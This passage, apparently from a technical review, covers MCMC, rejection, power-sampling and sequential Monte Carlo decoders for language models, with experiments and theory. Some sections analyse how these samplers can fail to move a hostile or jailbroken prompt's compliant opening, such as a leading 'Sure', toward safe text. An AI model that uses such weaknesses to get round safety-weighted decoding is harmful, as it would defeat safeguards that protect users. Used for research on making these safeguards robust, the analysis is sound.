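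Real text doesn't consist of independent two-token problems, so these figures are not forecasts. The difficulty also comes from proposing whole responses. A decoder that checked the next normaliser before choosing each first token would sample this example exactly, using computation proportional to its length.

A developer can't reliably tell from the candidates how much error remains. Suppose all 50 candidates in a test have weight 0.01. The proposal may match the target perfectly, or there could be a region with weight 1 that the proposal reaches only 1% of the time. That region would hold half the target's probability, yet 50 draws would miss it about 60% of the time. Kurennoy and colleagues formalize this problem as an impossibility theorem. In a case like this one, with chains of 17 candidates, any upper bound on the error that is valid 95% of the time must be at least 0.33 in at least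 45% of tests, even when the true error is zero.

What the weights do provide is a lower bound on the improvement over the local decoder. The bound is the expected value of

ln(average of ρ) − average of ln ρ

over the M candidates. A large value means that the correction has reduced the KL divergence substantially, but it says nothing about how much is left.

### Tests with exact answers

To measure the error directly, Kurennoy and colleagues built random models with a vocabulary of four tokens and responses of 3 to 10 tokens, then listed every response. The chain's first update removed 70% to 95% of the average KL divergence, depending on the setting.

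The table gives estimated total variation distances from the target for one problem in each of three settings. Every method except the local decoder uses nine candidates. Because of sampling noise, even exact samples from the target would have an estimated distance of about 0.002.

| Setting | Local decoder | Metropolis–Hastings | Resampling | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 0.238 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.472 |
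| 6 tokens, more concentrated probabilities | 0.516 | 0.038 | 0.087 | 0.215 |
| 10 tokens | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.412 |

Always returning the highest-weight candidate was worse than no correction on two of the three problems. The chain had a lower estimated error than resampling on all 23 problems tested, although a form of sequential Monte Carlo beat it on one.

Another test used two trained specialists, one for accuracy and one for brevity, on 50 GSM8K questions. It was limited to the next four tokens and the eight most likely tokens at each position so that an exact calculation was possible. Halfway through an answer, with equal weights and two candidates, the chain removed 96.8% of the average KL divergence and resampling removed 76.0%, but the starting divergence was only 0.0013 nats. At the start of an answer, with nine candidates, a single question accounted for about 98% of the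 chain's total advantage in two of the three weightings.

### Results on full responses

Nobody can calculate the output distribution for full responses, so the remaining experiments measured text quality and the lower bound on improvement. They used versions of Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small open-weight model from Google, with up to 17 candidates for each of 1,319 prompts.

On GSM8K, the chain with 17 candidates raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over the local decoder and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens. Resampling came within 0.14 points of the chain's accuracy. Majority voting on the same candidates was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than the chain, but its answers were longer. On one GPU, generating three candidates in parallel took only 16% to 20% longer than generating one.

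The experiment most relevant to safety used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Kurennoy and colleagues trained a helpful model and a harmless model on preferences generated by two small reward models based on GPT-2. The same reward models also scored the results. The table gives average scores in logits, the reward models' raw outputs. The chain used 17 candidates.

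| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness, local decoder | Helpfulness, chain | Harmlessness, local decoder | Harmlessness, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.611 | 1.534 | −0.832 | −0.790 |
| 0.50 | 1.802 | 1.690 | −1.043 | −0.953 |
| 0.75 | 1.989 | 1.875 | −1.231 | −1.164 |

The chain raised harmlessness by 0.042 to 0.090 logits and lowered helpfulness by 0.077 to 0.114 logits. All six changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, but they were small. In a separate test, the harmless model scored 0.629 logits higher on harmlessness than the helpful one, about seven times the chain's largest harmlessness gain.

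Changing the weight would have been a better way to increase harmlessness. Using the local decoder at weight 0.50 for about 41% of responses and at 0.25 for the rest would match the chain's helpfulness of 1.690, with a harmlessness of about −0.919 compared with the chain's −0.953. This would need one candidate instead of 17. The same comparison favours the local decoder at weight 0.75.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which are about closeness to the product target, not about raw reward. The chain favours text on which the specialists agree, and the reward models did not score that text higher overall. The weighted score fell at weights 0.50 and 0.75, and the change at 0.25 was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment also could not distinguish the chain from resampling on this score.

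No human judged the responses, and the experiment did not measure how often they were unsafe.

### Rejection sampling

If the scores have a known upper bound C, rejection sampling can draw from the target exactly. The sampler draws a response y from the base model and accepts it with probability s(y)/C. Otherwise, it draws again. The probability of drawing and accepting y is p(y|x) s(y)/C, which is proportional to the target, so the accepted response is an exact sample. The average number of draws is C/Z.

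When C is the highest score, Z/C is the quantity b that governs the chain's worst-case rate. Even so, the two methods give different results on the hostile prompt from the two-group example. Rejection sampling takes about 9,900 draws on average, and its output is then unsafe 1% of the time, as the target requires. The output of a chain stopped after 9,900 candidates is still unsafe about 37% of the time. The rejection sampler's running time is random, and it returns nothing until it accepts a response, so the system can refuse if time runs out. A chain always has a current response to return, even if it hasn't found a good one.

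For the product target, ρ never exceeds 1, so exact rejection sampling can use 1 as its bound. It accepts each response from the local decoder with probability ρ(y), which takes only 4/3 draws on average in the four-response example. But the number of draws grows with length much faster than the critical budget does. For 100 copies of the example, or 200 tokens, exact rejection sampling needs about three trillion draws on average, because even typical responses from the target have weights far below 1. The chain would reach a total variation distance of about 0.01 with roughly ten thousand candidates, according to the critical-budget approximation.

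Most reward models have no useful known maximum. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study how many draws an approximate sampler needs when all that is known is that an f-divergence between target and proposal is finite. Another option is to reject unpromising text earlier.

In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this for models that generate in steps, including diffusion models and ordinary language models with a length limit. They train a value model to predict the logarithm of c, the expected score over all possible completions of a partial response. At each step, the sampler proposes a continuation from the base model and accepts it with a probability that rises with its predicted value. If r/β always lies between −B and B, rejection sampling at every step draws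 exactly from the distribution defined by the predicted values, but it may need up to e^(2B) proposals per step on average, or about 400 when B = 3.

The learned baseline replaces the fixed limit B with a prediction of how high the next value is likely to be, given the text so far. The acceptance probability is then

min(1, exp(predicted value − baseline)).

The baseline is lower when a partial response is unlikely to lead to a high value, so the sampler no longer rejects nearly every continuation for being far below the maximum. A setting δ limits how often a proposal's value may exceed the baseline. A smaller δ gives more accurate samples but more rejections.

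In a two-dimensional test, the reward covered a region that the base model reached about once in 1,000 samples. The learned baselines closely matched full rejection sampling while using 5.5 times the compute of ordinary generation, compared with 69 times for full rejection. Both missed the true target because the value predictions were imperfect. In another test, LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, had to write three sentences starting with A, B and C. At the strongest reward setting, the learned baselines gave an average reward of 0.917 with 1.59 times the compute of ordinary generation. Full rejection sampling scored 0.923 with 12.6 times the compute, and best-of-two scored 0.893 with twice the compute.

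The efficiency gain is impressive, but the error guarantee is too loose to be useful for rare unsafe text. Madhow and colleagues used δ = 0.5 for the main LLaDA results, and at that value their bound on the total variation distance is at least 1, so any sampler satisfies it. Errors in the value model add another term to the bound, multiplied by e^(2B)/2, which is about 200 when B = 3.

### When the weights have no upper limit

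Without a finite bound on the ratio of target to proposal, exact rejection sampling is impossible, but a chain can still converge. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, replace the bound with a weaker condition: the average of the ratio raised to some power k, taken over proposals, must be finite for some k above 1. A chain that starts from the proposal distribution is then within

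constant / n^(k−1)

of the target in total variation after n steps. They also construct an example that converges almost this slowly, so the general rate can hardly be improved. Importance resampling has an error of order 1/n under slightly different conditions, so the chain has the better guarantee when k is above 2.

With an exponential target and proposals that decay five times as fast, k can be anything below 1.25. The guaranteed bound then shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps. If text length is limited, the ratio of target to proposal probability has a maximum, but the slow rate may still describe the chain's behaviour better if the largest ratios are too rare to appear within the budget.

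The choice of method also depends on whether the goal is to return one response or to estimate a probability. Importance sampling keeps every draw and weights it by the ratio. Deligiannidis and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in large samples, its estimate of an average over the target, such as π(U), never has higher variance than an average over the chain. A developer who wants to know how often the target is unsafe should therefore weight all the candidates, including those the chain would reject.

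## Power sampling: whether chains reach their target

Experiments on full responses rarely separate a chain that has not converged from a faulty reward. Power sampling removes the reward model. Its target raises the model's own probability for a whole response to a power α greater than 1:

π(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Z.

The power sampling target can be written as p times s, where the score is s(y) = p(y|x)^(α−1), which a developer can compute exactly for any response. Several research groups have run different samplers on this target, often with the same models and test questions, so it is the best-studied test of convergence on real language models. If all these samplers had reached the target, they would have returned the same distribution of text.

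The usual choice is α = 4, which makes the target extremely sharp. A response that is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as another under the base model is e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times as likely under the target. The log-probabilities of long responses commonly differ by tens of nats.

Sampling token by token at temperature 1/α gives a different distribution from the power target. Suppose first token A leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and first token B leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. Under the power target with α = 4, A has weight 0.4⁴ and B has weight 2 × 0.3⁴, so the response starts with A about 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling gives A weight 0.4⁴ and B weight 0.6⁴, so the response starts with A about 16% of the time. The power target gives more weight to openings that lead to a few very likely responses than to openings that lead to many less likely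 ones.

The score therefore favours predictable text, whether or not it is safe. The power raises the probability of a stock refusal with one standard wording, because harmful answers are usually spread over many wordings. It also raises the probability of a dangerous passage that the model has memorised. Experiments on power sampling can show whether chains converge, but they don't show how safe a chain with a safety score would be.

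### Karan and Du's blockwise sampler

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced this use of the power distribution. Its chain regenerates the end of a response, as QUEST and QAlign do, but builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens.

1. The model writes the first block.
2. The sampler picks a cut uniformly from all the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from the cut to the end of the current block.
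3. The acceptance rule decides between the old and new text, using the power distribution over texts of the current length as the target. Steps 2 and 3 run ten times.
4. The model adds another block, and the sampler returns to step 2, until the response is complete.

Each longer chain starts from text that the shorter ones have already improved, which avoids some very bad starting points.

The model writes its proposals at temperature 1/α. Let z be the sum, over all possible next tokens, of their probabilities raised to the power α. A proposal's probability is then p(ending)^α divided by the product of the z values along it. In the acceptance ratio the powers of p cancel, leaving

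R = (product of z along the new ending) / (product of z along the old ending).

The value of z is near 1 where the model puts almost all its probability on one token, and small where it spreads probability over several. At α = 4, a choice between two equally likely tokens gives z = 1/8. If a new ending has five more such choices than the old one and is otherwise similar, its acceptance probability is about (1/8)^5, or 1 in 33,000.

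Karan and Du compared their sampler with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling, and models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
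|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

These results are striking for a method without training or a reward model, but low-temperature sampling, which needs no chain, accounts for roughly 60% to 80% of the gain over ordinary sampling in every row.

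Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points with the first two steps per block and by at most that much again by the tenth, then stayed roughly level. For an average answer of 679 tokens, the sampler generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the response's length, because longer responses have more blocks and each rewrite is longer.

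### Conductance

A chain can keep changing a response and still be unable to move between very different kinds of response. Conductance measures how easily the chain leaves a region of responses. For a region A with at most half the target's probability, the conductance Φ(A) is the probability that the chain leaves A in one step when the current response is drawn from the target restricted to A. The conductance Φ of the whole chain is the smallest Φ(A) over all such regions.

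Low conductance implies a long mixing time. A chain that starts in A in this way leaves A within n steps with probability at most nΦ(A). The target puts at least half its probability outside A, so the total variation distance after n steps is at least 1/2 − nΦ(A). The chain therefore needs at least 1/(4Φ) steps to get within 1/4 of the target. In the earlier example, a chain that edits single words leaves "How are you?" with probability one in a million per step, so it needs at least 250,000 steps.

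For a chain that rewrites endings, the important regions are usually groups of responses that share an early decision. For example, a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction may differ from their second sentence onwards. The chain can refine either proof for hundreds of steps, but it can switch between them only by cutting before that sentence. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that acceptance rates also usually fall sharply as the rewritten part gets longer. By the time the chain rewrites from an early decision, it has often improved the current ending many times, while the proposed ending has not been improved at all.

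### Cutting where uncertainty jumps

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) tried to raise the conductance by choosing better cuts. Their paper shares its main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, with Karan and Du's. They call the method Entropy-Cut Metropolis–Hastings. It uses the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is high when several tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible. Entropy often stays high for a while after a decision, so the rule looks for the point where it rises. If h_t is the entropy before token t, the jump is

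Δ_t = max(0, h_t − h_{t−1}),

and the sampler cuts at t with probability proportional to Δ_t⁴. A position with twice the jump of another is 16 times as likely to be the cut.

Cut probabilities now depend on the response, so the acceptance ratio needs a correction, much like the length ratio in QAlign. The current and candidate responses share all the text before the cut, so the jump at the cut is the same in both, but the sum of Δ⁴ over the whole response differs. The correction multiplies R by the current response's sum divided by the candidate's, which makes the chain less likely to accept text with more large jumps. Without this factor, the chain would converge to the power target multiplied by that sum.

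Another entropy-guided sampler, from *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), does omit its correction. It chooses cuts just before uncertain tokens, skips blocks in which the model is confident throughout, and generates five candidate endings per step. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the standard chain with similar or better accuracy. Guo, Guo and colleagues call it an approximation and argue that the omitted factor is negligible because its logarithm averages almost exactly zero. But that average can hide large errors on individual steps. In the version with one candidate per step, the missing factor changed the acceptance ratio by more than about 10% on a third of steps. For 1.4% of accepted moves, the sampler could never have proposed the reverse move, so the exact formula would have rejected them.

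The theorem about Entropy-Cut describes possible responses as a tree. At most tokens there is only one way to continue, and at k tokens along each path the model makes a real choice. With T the length in tokens and b the position of the first choice, Zhou and colleagues prove that, under conditions described below:

- Entropy-Cut comes within total variation distance ε of the target in at most e^(2η) k log(1/ε) steps, where η measures how far the tree is from perfect symmetry.
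- Uniform cuts need at least a constant times T/b steps, where the constant depends on ε.

The first bound uses the same argument as Mengersen and Tweedie's theorem for independent proposals. All k jumps have the same size, so the rule cuts at the first choice with probability 1/k. After that cut, the model rewrites everything that can vary. In a symmetric tree, each step therefore draws a fresh sample from the target with probability at least 1/k. The second bound comes from conductance, because a uniform cut reopens the first choice with probability only b/T.

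Suppose a 500-token response contains ten decisions, and the first, between two equally good options, comes at token 5. Under perfect symmetry, Entropy-Cut gets within 0.01 of the target in at most 46 steps. With uniform cuts, a chain keeps its first decision with probability 0.99 at each step, so it needs about 390 steps to get equally close.

The theorem's conditions are strong. Every complete path must have nearly the same probability under the target, and the model must not propose any of them much too rarely. Entropy must jump by the same amount at every decision and nowhere else, and the branches after each decision must have identical structure. Zhou and colleagues choose this symmetric case because it requires the chain to explore many equally good options, and they state that the result extends to less regular trees. The theorem is also about a chain on complete responses, whereas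 both samplers use blocks in practice.

The near-equality assumption fails for rare unsafe text. If one side of a two-way choice has a target probability of one in a million, η must be at least 13 and the factor e^(2η) exceeds 10¹¹, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The chain may still reach its target much faster than this factor suggests, because the proof actually depends on how far the target's probabilities exceed the proposal's.

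Entropy is only a rough guide to where decisions are. In a test on MATH500 solutions, 63% of answers were distinct when continuations started from the tenth of positions with the largest entropy jumps, compared with 47% for the tenth with the smallest. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also labelled cuts on MATH500 without being told which sampler had made them. It judged only 19.6% of Entropy-Cut's cuts to be at decision points, though this was well above the 5.6% for uniform cuts.

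Accuracy improved less consistently. In a re-run with significance tests, Entropy-Cut scored significantly higher than uniform cuts in two of six comparisons. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 72.1% to 78.3% and Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score from 75.8% to 79.3%. The other four differences were not significant, and uniform cuts were slightly ahead in one of them.

### When a response's opening settles whether it is safe

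The same argument applies to refusals. Suppose the first 5 of 500 tokens determine whether a response refuses or complies with a harmful request. A uniformly chosen cut falls among those tokens in about 1% of steps, so the conductance between refusing and complying is at most about 1%. The actual value is lower, because the model may generate the same opening again and the acceptance rule may reject a different one.

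If the base model complies half the time and the target compliance rate is 1%, at least 37% of chains still comply after 30 steps, because 74% of chains have never reopened the choice of whether to comply. Reducing compliance to about 1% takes at least 390 steps. Building the response in blocks helps a little, because the early cuts are made in a shorter text and are more likely to reopen the choice. With ten steps per block, the sampler reopens it at least once in about 39% of runs, compared with 26% for 30 steps on the complete response.

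The hostile prompt from the two-group example is much harder. Only one in 10,000 new responses to it is safe, so a chain that resamples the opening in 1% of steps needs about a million steps to find a safe response.

Entropy-Cut could make this case worse. It favors cutting where the model is undecided, but a jailbreak is dangerous because the model is nearly certain to comply. When the model is 99.99% certain, the entropy at the choice of whether to comply is only about 0.001 nats, compared with 0.69 nats at a later choice between two equally likely phrasings. If entropy is near zero just before each choice, the rule is about 200 billion times as likely to cut at the phrasing.

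A developer could instead reserve a fixed share of cuts, say one in ten, for the start of the response. Because this share is the same for every response, it cancels from the acceptance ratio for those moves. This change would raise the limit on conductance from 1% to about 10%, though the model would still have to generate the rare safe opening.

The pseudocode in both papers called *Reasoning with Sampling* numbers tokens from 0 but starts cuts at 1, so code that follows it literally never replaces the first token. A response that begins with "Sure" will always keep that word. Zhou and colleagues note in an appendix that the convergence proof requires a cut at 0. The faster version of the sampler from Guo and colleagues rewrites only the current block, so once the first 192 tokens are complete, it can't change them.

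### Evidence from existing chains

The comparison of cutting rules is also a test of convergence. Entropy-Cut and uniform cuts have the same target, so their outputs should follow the same distribution if both chains have converged. On MATH500, their accuracies differed by about six points (p = 7 × 10⁻¹²), and the base model gave higher probabilities to Entropy-Cut's responses. At least one of the chains was therefore still measurably far from the target after ten steps per block. Entropy-Cut may be closer, but its higher accuracy doesn't prove this, because the target's accuracy is unknown.

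Response lengths also suggest that chains stop before reaching the power target. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, so the target tends to favour short text. In one case, a model trained to match it collapsed into very short answers. Karan and Du's chain, however, produced longer responses than the base model, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600.

The diversity of the answers also hints that the chains may not reach their target. As k grows, the share of problems that the chain solves at least once in k attempts stays as high as the base model's. Karan and Du count this as an advantage over GRPO, and it is one for users. But a target this sharp should give mostly similar answers, so part of the variety may come from chains that are still close to their different starting points.

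In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) plotted the log-probability of the chain's current text over 400 steps. As α increased, the chains moved less and settled in regions of high probability. The authors also ran a greedy version that ignores the proposal probabilities when deciding whether to accept new text. The two versions behaved increasingly alike at high α. The paper concludes that the chain becomes a hill climber, which accepts text mainly because it has higher probability under the base model.

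Changing α from 2 to 4 barely affects which candidates the chain accepts, because the target term dominates the proposal term over hundreds of tokens. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature 1/4, it proposes the first with probability 0.87, so the proposal term is close to 1. In the target, the same token contributes a factor of 0.5⁴, or 1/16. Over hundreds of tokens, gaps of tens of nats make most decisions to accept or reject nearly certain.

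A correct chain on a very sharp target would also climb to likely text and rarely leave it, so this behaviour alone does not show that the chain is failing. If a single response held 99% of the target's probability, for example, a converged chain would look stuck. A better test is whether chains with different openings end up with the same distribution of text. Still, the traces and the gap between the two cutting rules together make it unlikely that ten steps per block are enough.

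### Is the chain just a search for likely text?

Talwar and colleagues also argue that power sampling works by finding likely responses, whether or not it samples from the target. If so, picking the most likely of several independent responses should do nearly as well. However, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) report in *Power-SMC* that their sequential Monte Carlo method beat best-of-64 in all six comparisons. Yet the two papers' measurements nearly agree for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, which both tested.

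| Method | Accuracy in Azizi and colleagues (%) | Accuracy in Talwar and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| Best-of-n | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Best-of-n with selection every 64 tokens | not tested | 70.0 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | not tested |
| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 70.6 |

Selecting once, at the end, recovers about half of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. Selecting every 64 tokens, by keeping and copying the four most likely of 16 partial responses, recovers about nine-tenths, even though this method is not designed to sample from the power distribution. This is good evidence that repeated selection explains most of the improvement on this benchmark. However, the comparison is with Power-SMC, and Talwar and colleagues did not report the accuracy of the Metropolis–Hastings chain.

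On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, best-of-n scored slightly higher than Power-SMC on all three models that Talwar and colleagues tested. The largest lead was 0.7 points, or little more than one question.

Zhou and colleagues made the fairest comparison of the chain itself, testing it against best-of-n. For each question, they counted every token that Entropy-Cut generated, including rejected proposals, and let best-of-n draw responses until it had generated at least as many. Best-of-n then returned the response with the highest average log-probability per token.

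| Model and benchmark | Best-of-n, ordinary temperature | Best-of-n, low temperature | Entropy-Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 49.1 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2026 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, HumanEval | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

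Entropy-Cut scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, 9 of them significantly. Part of its lead comes from being compared with a weak selection rule. In three of the six settings, choosing among low-temperature responses by average log-probability gave lower accuracy than taking a single low-temperature response.

These results are compatible with the hill-climbing account. A chain can search better than best-of-n because it builds on good partial responses, yet still be far from its target distribution. He and colleagues found that best-of-n beat Karan and Du's uniform-cut chain, so which search is better may depend on the cutting rule. A good search is enough for a task with a correct answer. But a developer who relies on the target's low probability of unsafe text needs the chain to reach the target distribution, and accuracy on mathematics can't show whether it has.

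### Sequential Monte Carlo

Power-SMC writes 64 responses in parallel. After each token, it multiplies a response's weight by

p(token)^α / q(token),

where q is the probability with which the sampler chose the token. When a few responses hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones, drops the light ones and makes the weights equal again. At the end, it picks one response at random in proportion to the weights.

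Azizi and colleagues prove that temperature 1/α is the best choice of q among rules that don't look ahead. The factor is then z whichever token the sampler draws, so the current token adds no randomness to the weights. The weights still become unequal because the next token is more uncertain along some responses than others.

The effective sample size measures this drift. It is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling them to add up to one. It equals 64 if all 64 responses have equal weight, and 8 if eight of them share all the weight equally. Talwar and colleagues found that it fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and did so again after each round of copying. By the end, the surviving responses shared only six distinct beginnings. The log-probabilities of the outputs lay in a narrow band that hardly moved when α changed from 1.5 to 4, although that change greatly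 alters the target.

Azizi and colleagues reduce the problem by raising α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, which leaves the final target unchanged. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this improved accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Even so, each round of copying kept only about 14 of the 64 responses on average.

They found that Power-SMC and Metropolis–Hastings solved almost the same share of problems for every number of attempts up to 16, and took this as confirmation that both sample from the same distribution. This is weak confirmation, because two samplers that start from the same model could easily match on this measure before either has converged. The effective sample size also gives a direct reason to doubt that Power-SMC has converged.

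Its practical advantage is speed. Azizi and colleagues found that it took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 10 to 43 times for Metropolis–Hastings, whose steps must run one after another. The gap depends heavily on software. Zhou and colleagues used a faster inference engine and measured similar times for Metropolis–Hastings and their own version of the method Azizi and colleagues tested, both about ten times slower than ordinary decoding.

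For safety, the weakness of sequential Monte Carlo is that it cannot recover an opening during a run once it has dropped every response that begins with it. A Metropolis–Hastings chain has a chance of returning to that opening. On the hostile prompt, 64 openings drawn at ordinary temperature include a safe one in only about 0.6% of runs. If one does appear, its weight at the first round of copying depends on the text so far, because a score for finished responses is not yet available.

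### Replica exchange

Replica exchange does let new openings in. In its standard form, it runs several chains at once, on targets ranging from easy to the difficult one of interest, and sometimes swaps the states of neighbouring chains. Good states found on the easy targets can then reach the difficult one. In the version by He and colleagues, longer texts are the more difficult targets. Each chain holds a text one block longer than the chain before it, up to 16 blocks.

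A swap takes the text on the lower level and adds a newly written block, and removes the last block from the text on the upper level. If the sampler accepts, the two texts change places. For the power target, with proposals from q, the acceptance ratio is

[p(new block)^α / q(new block)] × [q(removed block) / p(removed block)^α].

Because the bottom of the ladder is an empty text, each swap there introduces a new opening. That opening must then be accepted in a swap at every level, so it takes at least 16 rounds to become part of a 16-block response. The experiments ran 30 rounds, so openings introduced in the second half of a run came too late to become part of the longest responses.

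On MATH500, replica exchange also made better use of extra computation than Karan and Du's chain, though sequential Monte Carlo gave better single answers. He and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of up to 15 responses was correct. By this measure, replica exchange solved fewer problems than sequential Monte Carlo with one response but more with 15, which suggests that it preserved more distinct lines of reasoning.

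The same ladder also works for reward-weighted targets of the form p × exp(r). If the base model writes the new blocks, the acceptance ratio becomes

exp(reward gained by adding the new block − reward lost by removing the old one).

For example, if the new block raises the reward by 0.2 and the removed block had raised it by 0.7, the acceptance probability is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

This needs a reward for unfinished text, but many safety classifiers score only complete responses. If every partial text received the same reward, the lower levels would sample from the base model, and the score would have no influence until the last swap. On the hostile prompt, nearly every text that reached the top level would then be unsafe.

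The only reward He and colleagues tested was the model's own confidence, measured by its average entropy over each block; they did not test an external reward. Adding the confidence reward raised accuracy on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 74.6% to as much as 77.4% for replica exchange, and from 77.0% to 77.7% for sequential Monte Carlo. A confidence score would be a poor substitute for a safety score on the hostile prompt, because the model is most confident there when it complies.

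## Measuring the rare outputs of a small story-writing model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use Metropolis–Hastings to search for rare text. They then correct for the bias this search introduces to estimate how often the base model would write such text on its own.

Their model was TinyStories-8M, which has about eight million parameters and learned from simple children's stories. Such a model should rarely write anything hard to read, so they used difficulty as a stand-in for unwanted behaviour. They measured it with the automated readability index:

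index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

Text with an index of 1 suits a child of five or six, and text with an index of 14 suits a university student. Every completion had 100 tokens and continued the same opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest. A second set of chains targeted completions with unusually high or low probability under the model.

### Tilting the model towards hard text

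Let a(y) be the index of the story with completion y. A tilted target multiplies the base model's probability by an exponential of the index:

p_θ(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(θ a(y)) / Z(θ).

The target is again p times s, but the score now gives more weight to the unwanted behaviour. The tilt θ corresponds to 1/β, and at θ = 0 the target is the base model.

The chain regenerates the end of the completion, as QUEST and QAlign do. All completions have the same length, so the length ratio is 1 and the acceptance probability is

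min(1, exp(θ (a(y′) − a(y)))).

A chain that starts from an ordinary story may take a long time to reach the text that is likely under a strong tilt. Dorman and colleagues therefore raised the tilt in ten stages of 40,000 steps, starting each stage from the last text of the previous one. They ran other chains with the model tilted towards very easy text. The reported totals imply ten chains in each direction.

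For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million completions directly from the model, or about 420 million tokens. The chains produced about 8 million completions from a similar number of tokens, because each step generated only 50 new tokens on average. They discarded the first 10% of each chain and all samples from any tilt whose Gelman–Rubin statistic, a measure of disagreement between chains, reached 1.1. After adding 200,000 direct samples, they had about 7 million completions.

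Gradual tilting needs a score with many levels, because a yes/no safety label gives the chain no guidance until it happens to produce unsafe text. Dorman and colleagues suggest tilting towards a smoother proxy, such as a count of suspicious words, but the chains would tend to miss unsafe text that avoids those words.

### Recombining the samples

Suppose a tilt multiplies the weight of hard text by 1,000, and half the samples from the tilted target are hard. The odds of hard text are 1 to 1 under the tilt, so they are 1 to 1,000 under the base model. A hundred independent samples from the tilted target would estimate the base model's odds to within about 20%, while direct sampling would need about 25,000 samples for the same precision.

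A real index has many levels, and no single tilt covers them all. Samples from a strong tilt contain plenty of hard text but almost no ordinary text to compare it with. Dorman and colleagues link the tilts with a method from computational chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which pools the samples and gives each one the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σ [α_k exp(θ_k a(y)) / Z_k], summed over all tilts k.

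α_k is the share of samples that came from tilt k. The paper prints it as one over the number of samples, which is evidently a mistake. The pooled samples follow a mixture of the tilted targets, and w(y) is the base model's probability of y divided by the mixture's. p(y|x) cancels in this ratio, so the method needs no token probabilities.

To estimate how often the base model produces some kind of text, we add up the weights of the samples of that kind and divide by the total number of samples. The normalising constants come from the same kind of average:

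Z_i = average of w(y) exp(θ_i a(y)) over the pooled samples.

Each w(y) depends on all the constants, so a program adjusts the constants until every equation holds, with Z fixed at 1 for the base model. This works only if neighbouring tilts often produce the same values of the index. If a gap separates two groups of tilts, the data don't determine how common one group's text is relative to the other's.

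We can also use the same samples to estimate π(U), the unsafe rate of a safety-weighted target, by multiplying each weight by the safety score s(y) and rescaling the weights to add up to one. The tilts must still lead towards unsafe text, even though the safety score favours safe text.

### How far the chains reached

Direct sampling covered only the range of readability found in the training data, with few or no samples in the tails. The recombined samples covered values well beyond that range and gave estimates for text that was orders of magnitude rarer. In tests with four other openings, the chains also reached more extreme values than direct sampling in nearly every case.

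Dorman and colleagues calculated 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole chains 100 times and repeating the analysis. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from direct sampling. But they measure how much the chains differ, so they don't reflect any error that all the chains share.

To look for such errors, they repeated the calculation at every tilt using only the first half of each chain's steps. Most estimates changed little between the half and full runs, but some in the tails changed by about as much as the estimate itself. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

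That may be optimistic. A change as large as the final estimate means the shorter run gave either about twice the final value or almost zero. If it gave almost zero, the second half of the run reached text that the first half had missed, and doubling the run again might reach more. Nobody has exact answers for this part of the tail, so the experiment can't show which is the case.

### What agreement between chains can't detect

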